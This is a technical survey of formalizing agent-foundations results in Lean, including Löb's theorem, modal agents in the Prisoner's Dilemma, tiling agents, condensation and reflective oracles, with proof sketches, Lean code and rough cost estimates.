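Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers larger sets of observables. In outline, each latent has a tag listing the observables it helps to explain, and the latents whose tags include an observable must together determine it. A good condensation lets someone answer a question about a few observables without looking up much irrelevant information. The score for a question is the sum of the entropies of the relevant latents, each conditional on the latents with larger tags. This score is never lower than the entropy of the observables in the question, and in a perfect condensation the two are equal for every question.

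With two observables, there is one shared latent and one private latent for each observable. If the cost of asking about X₁ equals H(X₁), then X₁ must determine the shared latent, and likewise for X₂. If the cost of asking about both equals H(X₁, X₂), then the observables are independent given the shared latent. When all three equalities hold, the shared latent is an exact natural latent, so this special case would make a good first lemma. The theory mainly concerns when two good condensations of the same observables must have corresponding latents, which is again the question of shared concepts.

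Condensation needs the same finite entropy lemmas as natural latents, but its definitions would take longer to write and review because they involve a family of latents indexed by sets. A Lean version may already exist.

### Rough costs

The hours in the table are rough guesses, and reuse and relevance are each scored out of 2. The estimate for condensation is the least reliable, and the others could be wrong by a factor of two.

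| Target | Prerequisites | Definitions | Proof | Review | Total | Reuse + relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fundamental theorem of finite factored sets | 5 | 15 | 50 | 15 | 85 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Cartesian frames, basic results | 0 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Translation theorem for natural latents | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 45 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Condensation, main comparison theorem | 10 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 130 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

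Natural latents score 2 for reuse because projects like Yan and colleagues' could import the entropy lemmas. They also score 2 for relevance because people have already used a formal statement to make progress on a related problem. Finite factored sets score 2 for relevance too, on the weaker ground that a formal proof might help with the infinite case. Cartesian frames would take little work to formalize, but no named open problem seems to require their basic results in Lean.

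The natural latents project should start by checking whether it can use the definitions in the existing Lean proof about stochastic latents. If it can, the translation theorem might take only a few days, and the same entropy lemmas would cover most of condensation's prerequisites.

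## Löb's theorem, modal agents and tiling agents

Two families of alignment results depend on Löb's theorem. In one, programs cooperate because they can prove things about each other. In the other, agents try to prove their successors will be safe. Both need a version of arithmetic that can describe its own proofs, which is much harder to formalize than finite sums of probabilities. But the Lean library Foundation already supplies most of it, so the remaining work is mainly formalizing the agents.

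### The proof of Löb's theorem

Payor's lemma needs two rules about □. Löb's theorem needs a slightly stronger form of those two and one more. Logicians call them the derivability conditions:

- D1: if ⊢ A, then ⊢ □A.
- D2: ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: ⊢ □A → □□A.

Suppose ⊢ □φ → φ. To prove φ, apply the diagonal lemma to the property "if x is provable, then φ". The lemma gives a sentence ψ with ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), so ψ amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". The rest takes nine steps:

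1. ⊢ ψ → (□ψ → φ). This is half of the equivalence.
2. ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). D1 puts a □ around step 1, and D2 moves it onto the two sides.
3. ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). This applies D2 to the right-hand side of step 2.
4. ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ. This is D3.
5. ⊢ □ψ → □φ. Steps 3 and 4 combine.
6. ⊢ □ψ → φ. Step 5 and the hypothesis form a chain.
7. ⊢ ψ. Step 6 is the other side of the equivalence.
8. ⊢ □ψ. This is D1 applied to step 7.
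9. ⊢ φ. This follows from steps 6 and 8.

In Lean, with `x` for φ and `y` for ψ, the argument is about as short as Payor's:

```lean
theorem loeb {S : Type} (imp : S → S → S) (box : S → S) (Proves : S → Prop)
    (chain : ∀ {a b c}, Proves (imp a b) → Proves (imp b c) → Proves (imp a c))
    (combine : ∀ {a b c}, Proves (imp a (imp b c)) → Proves (imp a b) →
      Proves (imp a c))
    (mp : ∀ {a b}, Proves (imp a b) → Proves a → Proves b)
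    (d1 : ∀ {a}, Proves a → Proves (box a))
    (d2 : ∀ a b, Proves (imp (box (imp a b)) (imp (box a) (box b))))
    (d3 : ∀ a, Proves (imp (box a) (box (box a))))
    (x y : S) (fwd : Proves (imp y (imp (box y) x)))
    (bwd : Proves (imp (imp (box y) x) y))
    (h : Proves (imp (box x) x)) : Proves x :=
  have s2 := mp (d2 _ _) (d1 fwd)
  have s3 := chain s2 (d2 _ _)
  have s6 := chain (combine s3 (d3 y)) h
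  mp s6 (d1 (mp bwd s6))
```

The hypotheses `fwd` and `bwd` are the two halves of the equivalence, and the numbers in `s2`, `s3` and `s6` match the steps above. Nearly all the work of machine-checking Löb's theorem is showing that a real system such as PA satisfies these hypotheses.

### Proving the conditions inside arithmetic

Foundation codes formulas and proofs as numbers, starting with finite sets. A number codes the set of positions at which its binary expansion has a 1, so 13, which is 1101 in binary, codes {0, 2, 3}. Foundation can then build sequences, formulas and proofs from sets. This coding relies on powers of 2, and even those have to be defined from addition and multiplication. Saitou and Noguchi point out that no coding is the natural one, and that every choice requires a lot of fiddly combinatorics.

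D1 is the easiest condition. If PA proves A, the code of the proof is a particular number that PA can check by calculation. D2 and D3 are harder because PA itself has to prove them, for all codes at once. For D2, PA must prove that a proof of A → B and a proof of A can be joined into a proof of B. For D3, PA must prove that whenever a number codes a proof of A, PA can also prove that such a number exists. This amounts to carrying out the argument for D1 inside PA.

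Written out literally, these would be formal proofs about formal proofs, in a system itself defined inside Lean. Saitou and Noguchi avoid this with Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that a sentence can be proved from a set of axioms if it holds in every structure that satisfies them. They take an arbitrary structure that satisfies the axioms of arithmetic and reason about its elements in ordinary Lean. According to the documentation of Formalized Formal Logic, the project behind Foundation, this also lets them use Mathlib's algebra. The disadvantage is that the completeness theorem shows only that a proof exists, not how long it is. The length doesn't matter for Löb's theorem, but it does for programs that can search only short proofs.

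Work on Foundation began in 2023. Saitou and Noguchi finished formalizing the second incompleteness theorem in September 2024, without AI-generated code. Anyone who formalizes an alignment theorem on top of Foundation doesn't have to repeat that work.

### Which library to use

Lawrence Paulson proved the second incompleteness theorem in Isabelle for a theory of hereditarily finite sets, which are built from the empty set in finitely many steps. Having sets in the theory makes it easier to encode formulas and proofs. Löb's theorem needs the same derivability conditions, so proving it would take little more work. But alignment papers usually work with PA, so a project based on Paulson's theory would have to restate their results or translate between the two theories. Andrei Popescu and Dmitriy Traytel later developed the incompleteness theorems in Isabelle from abstract conditions like D1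 to D3, and Foundation takes the same approach.

HOLMS is a modal logic library for the proof assistant HOL Light. In modal logic, □ is just a symbol that follows certain rules. GL, the logic for provability, has D1, D2 and the axiom □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's theorem in a single formula. Marco Maggesi and Cosimo Perini Brogi, whose work HOLMS extends, proved in HOL Light that GL is complete for its standard models and wrote a procedure that decides whether a formula is a theorem of GL. Neither result connects □ to proofs in arithmetic.

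Solovay's completeness theorem states that GL proves a modal formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained from it by replacing its propositional letters with arithmetical sentences and reading □ as provability in PA. Foundation's developers finished a machine-checked proof in April 2025, and Saitou and Noguchi know of no earlier one.

The modal fixed-point theorem is also useful for studying agents. If p ↔ A(p) and every p in A(p) is inside a □, the theorem shows that p is determined up to provable equivalence and gives a formula for it that doesn't mention p. For example, Gödel's sentence satisfies p ↔ ¬□p, and the solution is ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is a false sentence such as 0 = 1. Gödel's sentence is therefore equivalent to "PA is consistent". Reservoir's *Foundation* lists Löb's theorem and Solovay's theorem among its main results, but not this one. It could still be in the code, so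 a formalizer should search for it before proving it.

### FairBot and other modal agents

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Programs that can read each other's source code have more options than people do. For example, a program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then one extra space in the other program's code would make it defect.

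Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, designed programs that respond to what the opponent does instead of how its code is written. Their FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If PA proves φ, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. PA can verify this reasoning, so PA ⊢ □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ φ.

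FairBot also can't be exploited. It cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it never cooperates with a defector as long as PA proves no falsehoods.

FairBot is a modal agent, meaning that a modal formula describes its behavior. Arbital's *Modal combat* explains that every reference to the opponent is inside a □, and that the outcome of a match is the fixed point of the two formulas. One can calculate this fixed point level by level, without searching for proofs. At level 0, every statement □A counts as true. At each later level, □A counts as true if A was true at all lower levels. The answers eventually stop changing, and the final ones are the real outcome, again assuming that PA proves no falsehoods.

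Here are FairBot's matches against itself, DefectBot (which always defects), and a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. C means cooperate, D means defect, and FairBot's action comes first.

| Opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| Cooperates unless it proves defection | C, D | D, C | D, C |

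FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. PrudentBot, another of Barasz and colleagues' agents, defects against such programs. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot. FairBot does defect against DefectBot, but only because its search for a proof fails. To prove that the search fails, PA would have to prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore checks the second condition in a stronger system, PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. This lets it cooperate with FairBot and with itself.

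These results have already been machine-checked, so they are no longer candidates. Duclaux and colleagues credit A. M. Berns with a 2026 Lean version of the modal agents, in the Formalized Agent Foundations library. Like the original paper, this version allows proofs of any length.

### Programs with a limited search

FairBot can't run on a real computer, because a search for a proof that doesn't exist never ends. DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", looks only at proofs of at most k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues mechanized the theory of such programs on top of Foundation. In their system S, a slight extension of PA, a proof's length is its number of symbols.

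They designed the definitions and theorem statements, and AI agents based on Claude wrote most of the code. The project took about two months, with changes recorded on 23 days. The result has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, with no `sorry` and no extra axioms.

| Part | Days with changes | Lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System S, programs, and bounded Löb's theorem assuming a bounded D3 | 4 | 23,000 |
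| Proof of the bounded D3 | 5 | 96,000 |
| Outcomes of matches between 12 programs | 8 | 20,000 |
| Programs with partial information about each other | 2 | 14,000 |
| Reorganization and audit | 5 | 6,000 |

Critch proved the bounded Löb's theorem. Suppose S proves that, for all large k, a statement about k is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. Then the statement has such a proof for all large enough k. This is why two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate once k is large enough.

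The bounded D3 makes up three-fifths of the code. It states that if φ has a proof of ℓ symbols, then S can prove that such a proof exists, and the length of S's proof is at most a degree-16 polynomial in ℓ. Critch had assumed a linear bound. The weaker bound is enough because the argument uses it only for proofs that are very short compared with k.

A reader has to trust ten definitions, including proof length, the coding of programs and the rule for what a program plays. This is very few for a project this size, but the count leaves out Foundation's definitions of formulas and proofs, which anyone who hasn't reviewed Foundation also has to trust.

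An earlier version, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covered nine programs and included 45 outcome theorems that people had proved by hand. An AI system re-proved 40 of them on its own from ordinary-language descriptions of the strategies. So for matches between small programs, the proofs no longer take much human time once the definitions are in place.

### Two open problems and a mistaken example

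In 2022, Critch and two co-authors published a list of open problems about such programs. One was to determine the outcome when DupocBot plays CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. With unlimited proofs, this is the match in the last row of the FairBot table, and deriving the outcome takes three lines. With limited proofs, the levels no longer determine the outcome.

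Duclaux and colleagues solved it using symmetry. System S has two constants for the actions, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Swapping the constants throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa, so they must play opposite actions against each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so for every k, DupocBot must defect and CupodBot must cooperate.

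The result depends on the design of S. If S had coded cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, swapping the two could change the length of a proof, and the argument would fail. A program's code number is also a problem because it stays the same when the constants are swapped, so Duclaux and colleagues had to write program names in a special form that changes correctly with the swap. They have therefore settled the question for S, but the original question left the proof system largely unspecified.

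The same 2022 paper contains an incorrect example, in which a program called DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. A false assumption implies anything, so this proof also yields a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects". DIMCID finds that proof and defects. By the bounded Löb's theorem, DIMCID therefore defects against every opponent once k is large enough. This also solves another problem on the list, since DupocBot must then defect against DIMCID.

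Neither argument needed a computer, and a careful reader could have found the few-line correction to the example in 2022. But mechanization required someone to work out the outcome of every match instead of relying on intuition, which is often unreliable for programs like these.

### The bounded consistency problem

The 12 programs in the main library have 78 possible pairings. Lean theorems settle 69 of them, and the other nine depend on an open question about the lengths of proofs.

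A version of PrudentBot limited to proofs of at most k symbols has difficulty cooperating with DupocBot(k). To cooperate, it must prove that DupocBot(k) would defect against DefectBot. DupocBot(k) would defect because it searches all proofs of up to k symbols and finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot therefore has to prove, in at most k symbols, that this entire search finds nothing.

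This isn't always possible. Consider a program that looks for a proof that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. So the search fails and the program defects against itself, but S has no proof of this short enough for the program to find.

For PrudentBot, the question reduces to one about consistency. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". For any particular n, S can prove Con(n) by checking every possible proof up to that length, but the resulting proof is enormous. Logicians know that the shortest proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0. Whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols is an open question, as far as Duclaux and colleagues know. They call it the bounded consistency problem.

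The "about n" requirement is strict. If the shortest proof took 2n symbols, PrudentBot's search would fail, and it would defect against both DupocBot and copies of itself. If the short proofs exist, it cooperates with both. Where an outcome depends on whether the short proofs exist, the Lean theorem states what happens in each case, so the library doesn't assume either one.

A PrudentBot with two budgets might avoid the problem, just as the original uses two systems. It could search for proofs of cooperation up to k symbols long and use a much higher limit for the check against DefectBot. The 2022 list specifies a single budget, but someone who wants a prudent program that cooperates has no reason to require one.

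### How large must k be?

In MAIS-01, Levine asks for an explicit version of the bounded Löb's theorem. The first goal is to find a specific number k above which two copies of a bounded FairBot (the same program as DupocBot) are certain to cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues have done much of the groundwork by fixing a proof system and a coding and proving the bounded D3. They show that two DupocBots cooperate for all large enough k, but not how large k must be. Parts of their argument use the completeness theorem, which provides proofs of unknown length. To calculate a threshold for k, someone would have to replace those parts with proofs whose symbols can be counted.

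The number could also be too large to be useful. With a polynomial of degree 16, even a 100-symbol proof gives a bound of around 10³² symbols. Lowering the degree might therefore be more useful than finding a first explicit threshold.

Levine's statement of the problem refers to "the repaired cooperation argument" without explaining what had to be repaired. It was most likely Critch's assumption about how much computation it takes to check proofs. If so, the repaired argument is the one that uses a bound proved for a specific system to show that two FairBots cooperate. Anyone who starts on MAIS-01 should confirm this with Levine, because a different repair could change which lemmas are needed.

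Levine also suggests a small experiment that could come first. Someone would write a bounded proof search for a weak system, give it two simple agents, and record the smallest k at which they cooperate. This would take little work and would show whether realistic thresholds are near the theoretical bounds.

### Why an agent can't approve its own kind

Löb's theorem is an obstacle for tiling agents. Suppose such an agent and its planned successor both reason in a system T, and each acts only if T proves that the action leads to a goal G.

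To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will lead to G. Let b be the sentence "the successor takes this action", for one of the actions available to it. The agent knows that the successor acts only on proofs, so if the successor takes the action, then □(b → G). What the agent needs is b → G. To get from one to the other, T would have to prove

> □(b → G) → (b → G).

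By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves b → G, so the agent can approve only those actions of the successor that it could have justified itself. If T doesn't prove b → G, there is no real danger, because the successor will never find a proof and so will never take the action. But T can't prove that the successor won't find one, because that would amount to proving T's own consistency. The agent therefore has to work out all of its successor's decisions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor.

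One way around this is to give each successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the sentence "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every φ. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. If everything PA proves is true, then everything these systems prove is also true, because each adds only true sentences.

An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀. If the successor takes an action, T₀ has proved b → G, and the added sentences imply that b → G is true. Likewise, an agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. The chain ends at T₀, whose agent can't approve any successor in this way. Each generation reasons in a weaker system than the one before, while a self-improving agent would want the systems to get stronger.

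An endless chain can cause a different problem, called the procrastination paradox. Suppose the goal is for some agent to eventually press a button, and each agent can either press it or leave it to its successor. If every agent can prove that its successor will press the button or ensure that a later agent does, every agent may leave it alone, and then nobody ever presses it. This can't happen in a finite chain, because the last agent has no successor to leave it to.

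### What a Lean version of the chain would need

The obstacle follows from Foundation's Löb's theorem in about one line. The chain needs more:

- **The systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on.** Foundation's □ works for a theory only if arithmetic can recognize its axioms by a mechanical check, so the formalizer has to prove this for every system in the chain. If each agent has finitely many possible actions, each system only has to add finitely many sentences, which makes this much easier.
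- **A way to talk about actions and goals in arithmetic.** The simplest approach is to treat the environment as a program and the goal as a statement about its output. Some of Duclaux and colleagues' definitions for programs might be reusable.
- **A definition of an agent that builds a successor.** It has to include what the agent knows about the successor's code, since the argument depends on the agent knowing that its successor acts only on proofs.
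- **A proof that everything the systems prove is true**, so that no agent in the chain takes an action that misses the goal.

When there are infinitely many possible actions, the agent needs a single sentence that covers them all, not just a separate sentence for each: "for every action x, if the weaker system proves that x leads to G, then x leads to G". Logicians call this uniform reflection, and a first version should leave it out.

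The definitions would also need test lemmas. An agent that never builds anything trivially satisfies "every successor it builds is safe", so the formalizer should prove that some agent in the chain builds a successor and that the successor does something useful. Another good test would be the button example, which should come out as a failure for endless chains and a success for finite ones.

Berns's library should be the first place to look, because its name suggests that it may cover more than modal agents.

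### Later work on tiling

The chain is an early, partial solution. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the original paper, presents it mainly as a way to expose harder problems. Two of these are finding a version for agents with limited computing power and finding a similar rule for agents that use probabilities. New evidence can lower a probability but can't invalidate a proof, so an agent that uses probabilities can't require its successor to keep every conclusion the agent has reached.

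More recent work uses logical induction, which gives agents a form of trust in their own future beliefs that Löb's theorem doesn't rule out. A later post, *seeking collaborators*, reports a limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction. It describes this area as having the clearest open problems and the easiest new theorems to find, but concedes that the whole area might be solved before it produces significant insight. Formalizing these results in Lean would require formalizing logical induction first, and little of the code for the chain would carry over.

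### Do real agents work like this?

Today's AI systems don't decide what to do by searching for proofs about each other. Even in the bounded theory, nobody runs the programs. Duclaux and colleagues note that the searches are finite but impractical, so they prove the outcomes instead of computing them. They also acknowledge a wide gap between these toy programs and large neural networks.

Levine describes a rival approach that is closer to what a real system could do. Each program runs its opponent's code to see what the opponent does, but occasionally acts without running it, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever. Supporters consider this more robust than relying on Löb's theorem. If they are right, the bounded theory matters less for cooperation between real systems, though it would still show what is possible in principle.

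Another reason to doubt tiling is that any system that learns is modifying itself, and current systems do this all the time without proving anything. Löb's theorem blocks an agent that insists on certainty. Someone who thinks good evidence is enough doesn't need the chain, but would still have to explain what good evidence about a smarter successor would look like.

### Rough costs

The hours are guesses that assume neither Foundation nor Berns's library already contains the result. Reuse and relevance are scored out of 2, as before.

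| Target | Prerequisites | Definitions | Proof | Review | Total | Reuse + relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modal fixed-point theorem | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Tiling obstacle and finite chain | 15 | 25 | 15 | 25 | 80 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Explicit k for two DupocBots | 20 | 10 | 200 | 20 | 250 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The modal fixed-point theorem would be useful to anyone who works on provability logic, but no named alignment problem depends on it. The tiling chain scores 1 for relevance because the open problem of tiling with probabilities builds on it, and a paper proof serves that purpose just as well.

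The estimate for the explicit k is the least reliable, because the problem is open and the 200-hour figure could be wrong by a factor of five. This target would also gain the most if proofs took less time. At the current estimates it scores 1.2 points per 100 hours, against 2.5 for the tiling chain. If proofs took a tenth of the time, it would score 4.3 and the chain only 3.0, because most of the work on the chain is in definitions and review. Both would still rank below the translation theorem for natural latents, which scores about 9 points per 100 hours even without faster proofs.

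## Reflective oracles and the fixed-point theorems they need

Modal agents predict each other by searching for proofs. Programs with a reflective oracle can instead query it for the probability that another program outputs 1, even if that program is querying the oracle about them. The definition of a reflective oracle is short, but proving that one exists takes a fixed-point theorem.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players were deterministic programs that could read each other's code and predict each other perfectly, the loser would have foreseen the loss and chosen differently, so two such programs can't exist. An oracle for the ordinary halting problem doesn't help, because it can't in general predict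 programs that use the same oracle.

### The definition

A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a program and p is a rational number between 0 and 1. Write O(M, p) for the probability that the oracle answers yes. M may flip coins and query the oracle, and every call gets an independent answer. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1.
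- If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, then O(M, p) = 0.

Otherwise the oracle may answer yes with any probability.

Let a be the probability that the oracle answers yes when a program asks about itself. The contrarian program, which asks at p = ½ and does the opposite, outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. As before, a = ½ is consistent. It is the only consistent value, because the conditions would require a to be 1 if it were below ½ and 0 if it were above ½. The same argument gives a = ⅔ for a contrarian that asks at p = ⅓.

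An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions 0 and 1. Let u₀ and u₁ be their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than ½. It takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. The agent therefore always takes the better action, and the oracle may randomize only if the two are equally good.

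Fallenstein and colleagues prove that when several such agents play a game, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, for example, each agent plays heads half the time. The existence of a reflective oracle therefore implies Nash's theorem for these games, at least when the payoffs are rational numbers, so any proof that reflective oracles exist must be strong enough to prove this case of Nash's theorem.

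### Programs that never halt

The `Reflective` definition from the earlier test-lemma example is correct only for programs that are certain to halt. It requires the oracle to answer no whenever M outputs 1 with probability less than p. For any p > 0, this forces a no when M never halts, even though M doesn't output 0 either.

A more general definition needs some model of a running program. In this one, `S` is the type of program states, and a program is simply the state it starts in:

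```lean
inductive Step (S : Type) where
  | halt (output : Bool)
  | goto (s : S)
  | coin (s t : S)
  | ask (m : S) (p : ℚ) (yes no : S)

noncomputable def prob {S : Type} (step : S → Step S) (O : S → ℚ → ℝ)
    (b : Bool) : ℕ → S → ℝ
  | 0, _ => 0
  | n + 1, s => match step s with
    | .halt c => if c = b then 1 else 0
    | .goto t => prob step O b n t
    | .coin t u => (prob step O b n t + prob step O b n u) / 2
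    | .ask m p yes no =>
      O m p * prob step O b n yes + (1 - O m p) * prob step O b n no

def ReflectiveOracle {S : Type} (step : S → Step S) (O : S → ℚ → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ m p, 0 ≤ O m p ∧ O m p ≤ 1 ∧
    ((∃ n, prob step O true n m > p) → O m p = 1) ∧
    ((∃ n, prob step O false n m > 1 - p) → O m p = 0)
```

Here `prob step O b n s` is the probability that a program in state `s` outputs `b` within `n` steps, where `true` stands for 1 and `false` for 0. In Lean, `p` can be any rational number, which is harmless because the conditions determine the answer when `p` is below 0 or above 1.

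A good test is a stubborn program that keeps asking about itself at ½ until it gets a no, and then outputs 1:

```lean
def stubborn : Option Bool → Step (Option Bool)
  | some b => .halt b
  | none => .ask none (1/2) none (some true)

example : ∃ O, ReflectiveOracle stubborn O := sorry
```

If a is below 1, a no eventually arrives, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 and a must be 1, a contradiction. If a is 1, the program never halts, and the old definition requires a = 0, so no oracle can satisfy it. The new definition allows a = 1 because the program never outputs 0, and the test lemma is true.

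### The existence proof

The stubborn program also shows why the proof is delicate. The program's probability of outputting 1 stays at 1 as *a* approaches 1, then drops to 0 when *a* reaches 1. Fixed-point theorems don't allow jumps like this.

Fallenstein and colleagues get around the problem by introducing a second unknown. Besides the oracle's answers, they assign every program state a value between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability of outputting 1. They require only that values agree from one step to the next. A state that has output 1 gets the value 1, a state that has output 0 gets 0, and a state that flips a fair coin gets the average of the two states that may follow. For the stubborn program, the value v has to satisfy

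> v = a · v + (1 − a) · 1.

If a is below 1, v is 1. If a is 1, v can be anything, so the jump has become an interval of allowed values.

The proof then defines a map that sends each pair of answers and values to a set of updated pairs. The updated answer to (M, p) is yes if the value of M is above p, no if it is below p, and anything if they are equal. The updated values come from running each machine for one step. At a fixed point, induction on the number of steps shows that the value of M is at least the probability that M outputs 1, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0. Both conditions for a reflective oracle follow.

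The proof has infinitely many unknowns, one for every query and one for every program state. Kakutani's theorem handles only finitely many, so the proof uses the infinite-dimensional version, which Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg published separately in 1952. This version applies because the space of possible answers and values is compact and convex, each set of updates is nonempty, closed and convex, and the map has a closed graph, meaning that limits of allowed updates are still allowed.

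### A proof from Brouwer's theorem

One can avoid the infinite-dimensional theorem by solving larger and larger finite versions of the problem and taking a limit. Each finite version needs only Brouwer's theorem.

List all the queries as (M₁, p₁), (M₂, p₂) and so on. At level n, keep the first n queries and stop every program after n steps. Also stop any program that makes a query outside the first n, without output. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the probabilities of a yes, and let sᵢ(x) be the probability that Mᵢ outputs 1. Only finitely many runs are possible, so sᵢ is a polynomial in these probabilities. Now look for an x that satisfies, for every i,

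> xᵢ = n · (sᵢ(x) − pᵢ), replaced by 0 if it is negative and by 1 if it is above 1.

This is a steep but continuous version of the rule "answer yes if sᵢ is above pᵢ". The right-hand side maps the cube [0, 1]ⁿ continuously to itself, so Brouwer's theorem gives a solution.

For the contrarian, the equation is x = n(½ − x), with the solution x = n/(2n + 2). This is 0.45 at level 9 and 0.495 at level 99, and it approaches ½. In the Lean model, the stubborn program can ask n − 1 times within n steps, so its equation is x = n(½ − xⁿ⁻¹). The solution is about 0.91 at level 10 and 0.993 at level 100, and it approaches 1. (Both calculations assume that the query in question is among the first n.)

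To get an oracle for all queries, we set the missing answers at each level to 0 and choose a sequence of levels along which every answer converges. Such a sequence exists because a countable product of copies of [0, 1] is compact. We still have to show that the limit O is reflective.

Suppose Mᵢ outputs 1 with probability greater than pᵢ when it runs with O. Then for some T and some δ > 0, it outputs 1 within T steps with probability pᵢ + δ. Mᵢ can make only finitely many different queries in T steps, so this probability depends continuously on finitely many answers. It therefore stays above pᵢ + δ/2 at every high enough level in the sequence. Once n is also at least 2/δ, the formula gives xᵢ = 1, so the limit is 1. If Mᵢ outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − pᵢ, the same argument shows that sᵢ is eventually below pᵢ, so xᵢ is 0.

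The argument works because output probabilities are lower semicontinuous in the oracle, which means they can drop in the limit but can't jump up. The stubborn program outputs 1 with probability about 0.51 at level 100, and with probability 0 in the limit. Such drops don't violate the definition, because each of its conditions applies only when an output's probability is above some bound. If a probability is above the bound in the limit, it is also above the bound at all high enough levels.

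I would use this proof in Lean. It needs Brouwer's theorem on a cube, the compactness of a product (already in Mathlib), and a proof by induction that `prob` is continuous for each fixed number of steps. Fan and Glicksberg's theorem would be useful to more people, but a formalizer would probably have to prove it first. *Schauder fixed-point theorem*, a problem page on Lean FRO's leaderboard site, reports that neither Mathlib nor its open pull requests contain even Schauder's theorem, an infinite-dimensional version of Brouwer's for ordinary continuous maps. Researchers in differential equations also want Schauder's theorem.

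### Brouwer and Kakutani in Lean

The Schauder page also lists Brouwer's theorem as in progress in a Mathlib pull request. According to Lean's *Kakutani fixed-point theorem*, a search of Mathlib for "kakutani" finds only an unrelated theorem about representing measures. The page states Kakutani's theorem in Lean but leaves the proof blank.

That statement assumes the map is well behaved on all of ℝᵈ, although the theorem concerns only a compact convex set K. A user whose map is defined only on K first has to extend it, for example by giving each point outside K the same set as the nearest point of K. This is easy, but the user has to notice that it is necessary.

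Complete proofs exist outside Mathlib. The GitHub user harfe proves both theorems in *fixed-point-theorems-lean4* with no `sorry`. The proof of Brouwer's theorem cuts a cube into small cubes and uses a version of Sperner's lemma, a counting argument about colored corners. The proof of Kakutani's theorem builds on Brouwer's. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (2026) uses 4,768 lines and starts from Scarf's theorem in combinatorics. It proves Brouwer's theorem for a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in another dimension), extends it to products of simplices, and derives the existence of Nash equilibria. A cube is a product of line segments, which are one-dimensional simplices, so either project covers the case the oracle needs.

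These proofs are as reliable as proofs in Mathlib, but they are less useful to other people. In *Brouwer's theorem*, a thread on Lean's chat forum, metakuntyyy (2024) proposed translating an old Lean 3 proof into Lean 4 to do some game theory. Three months later, Bailey (2024) asked on the same forum whether Brouwer's theorem was in Mathlib, having seen that a formalization existed but not found it in the library, and offered to add it. People have now proved the theorem in Lean at least three times, partly because nobody could simply import an earlier proof.

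Proofs outside Mathlib can be hard to use as well as hard to find. Two outside projects may need different versions of Mathlib, and then nobody can use them together until someone updates one. They may also define the same object differently, so a user has to prove the definitions equivalent. When Mathlib changes, its maintainers repair the proofs in the library but not those in outside projects.

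For a single project on reflective oracles, it would be enough to copy harfe's proof and pin the Mathlib version. Whether alignment researchers should do the extra work of getting such theorems into Mathlib is a separate question.

### What is missing for oracle programs

The existence proof works for any countable type `S` and any `step` function, so a first project can prove the theorem in that form without defining a Turing machine. Self-reference is also easy in this form, because a state can refer to itself in a query, as `stubborn` does.

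The later theory needs an actual programming language. Mathlib has models of deterministic computation, but a formalizer would also need the following for programs that flip coins and query a probabilistic oracle:

- a way to code programs as numbers, and a universal program that can run any of them
- Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program obtain its own code
- a theory of semimeasures, which are like probability distributions except that the total can be less than 1, because a program may never produce its next output

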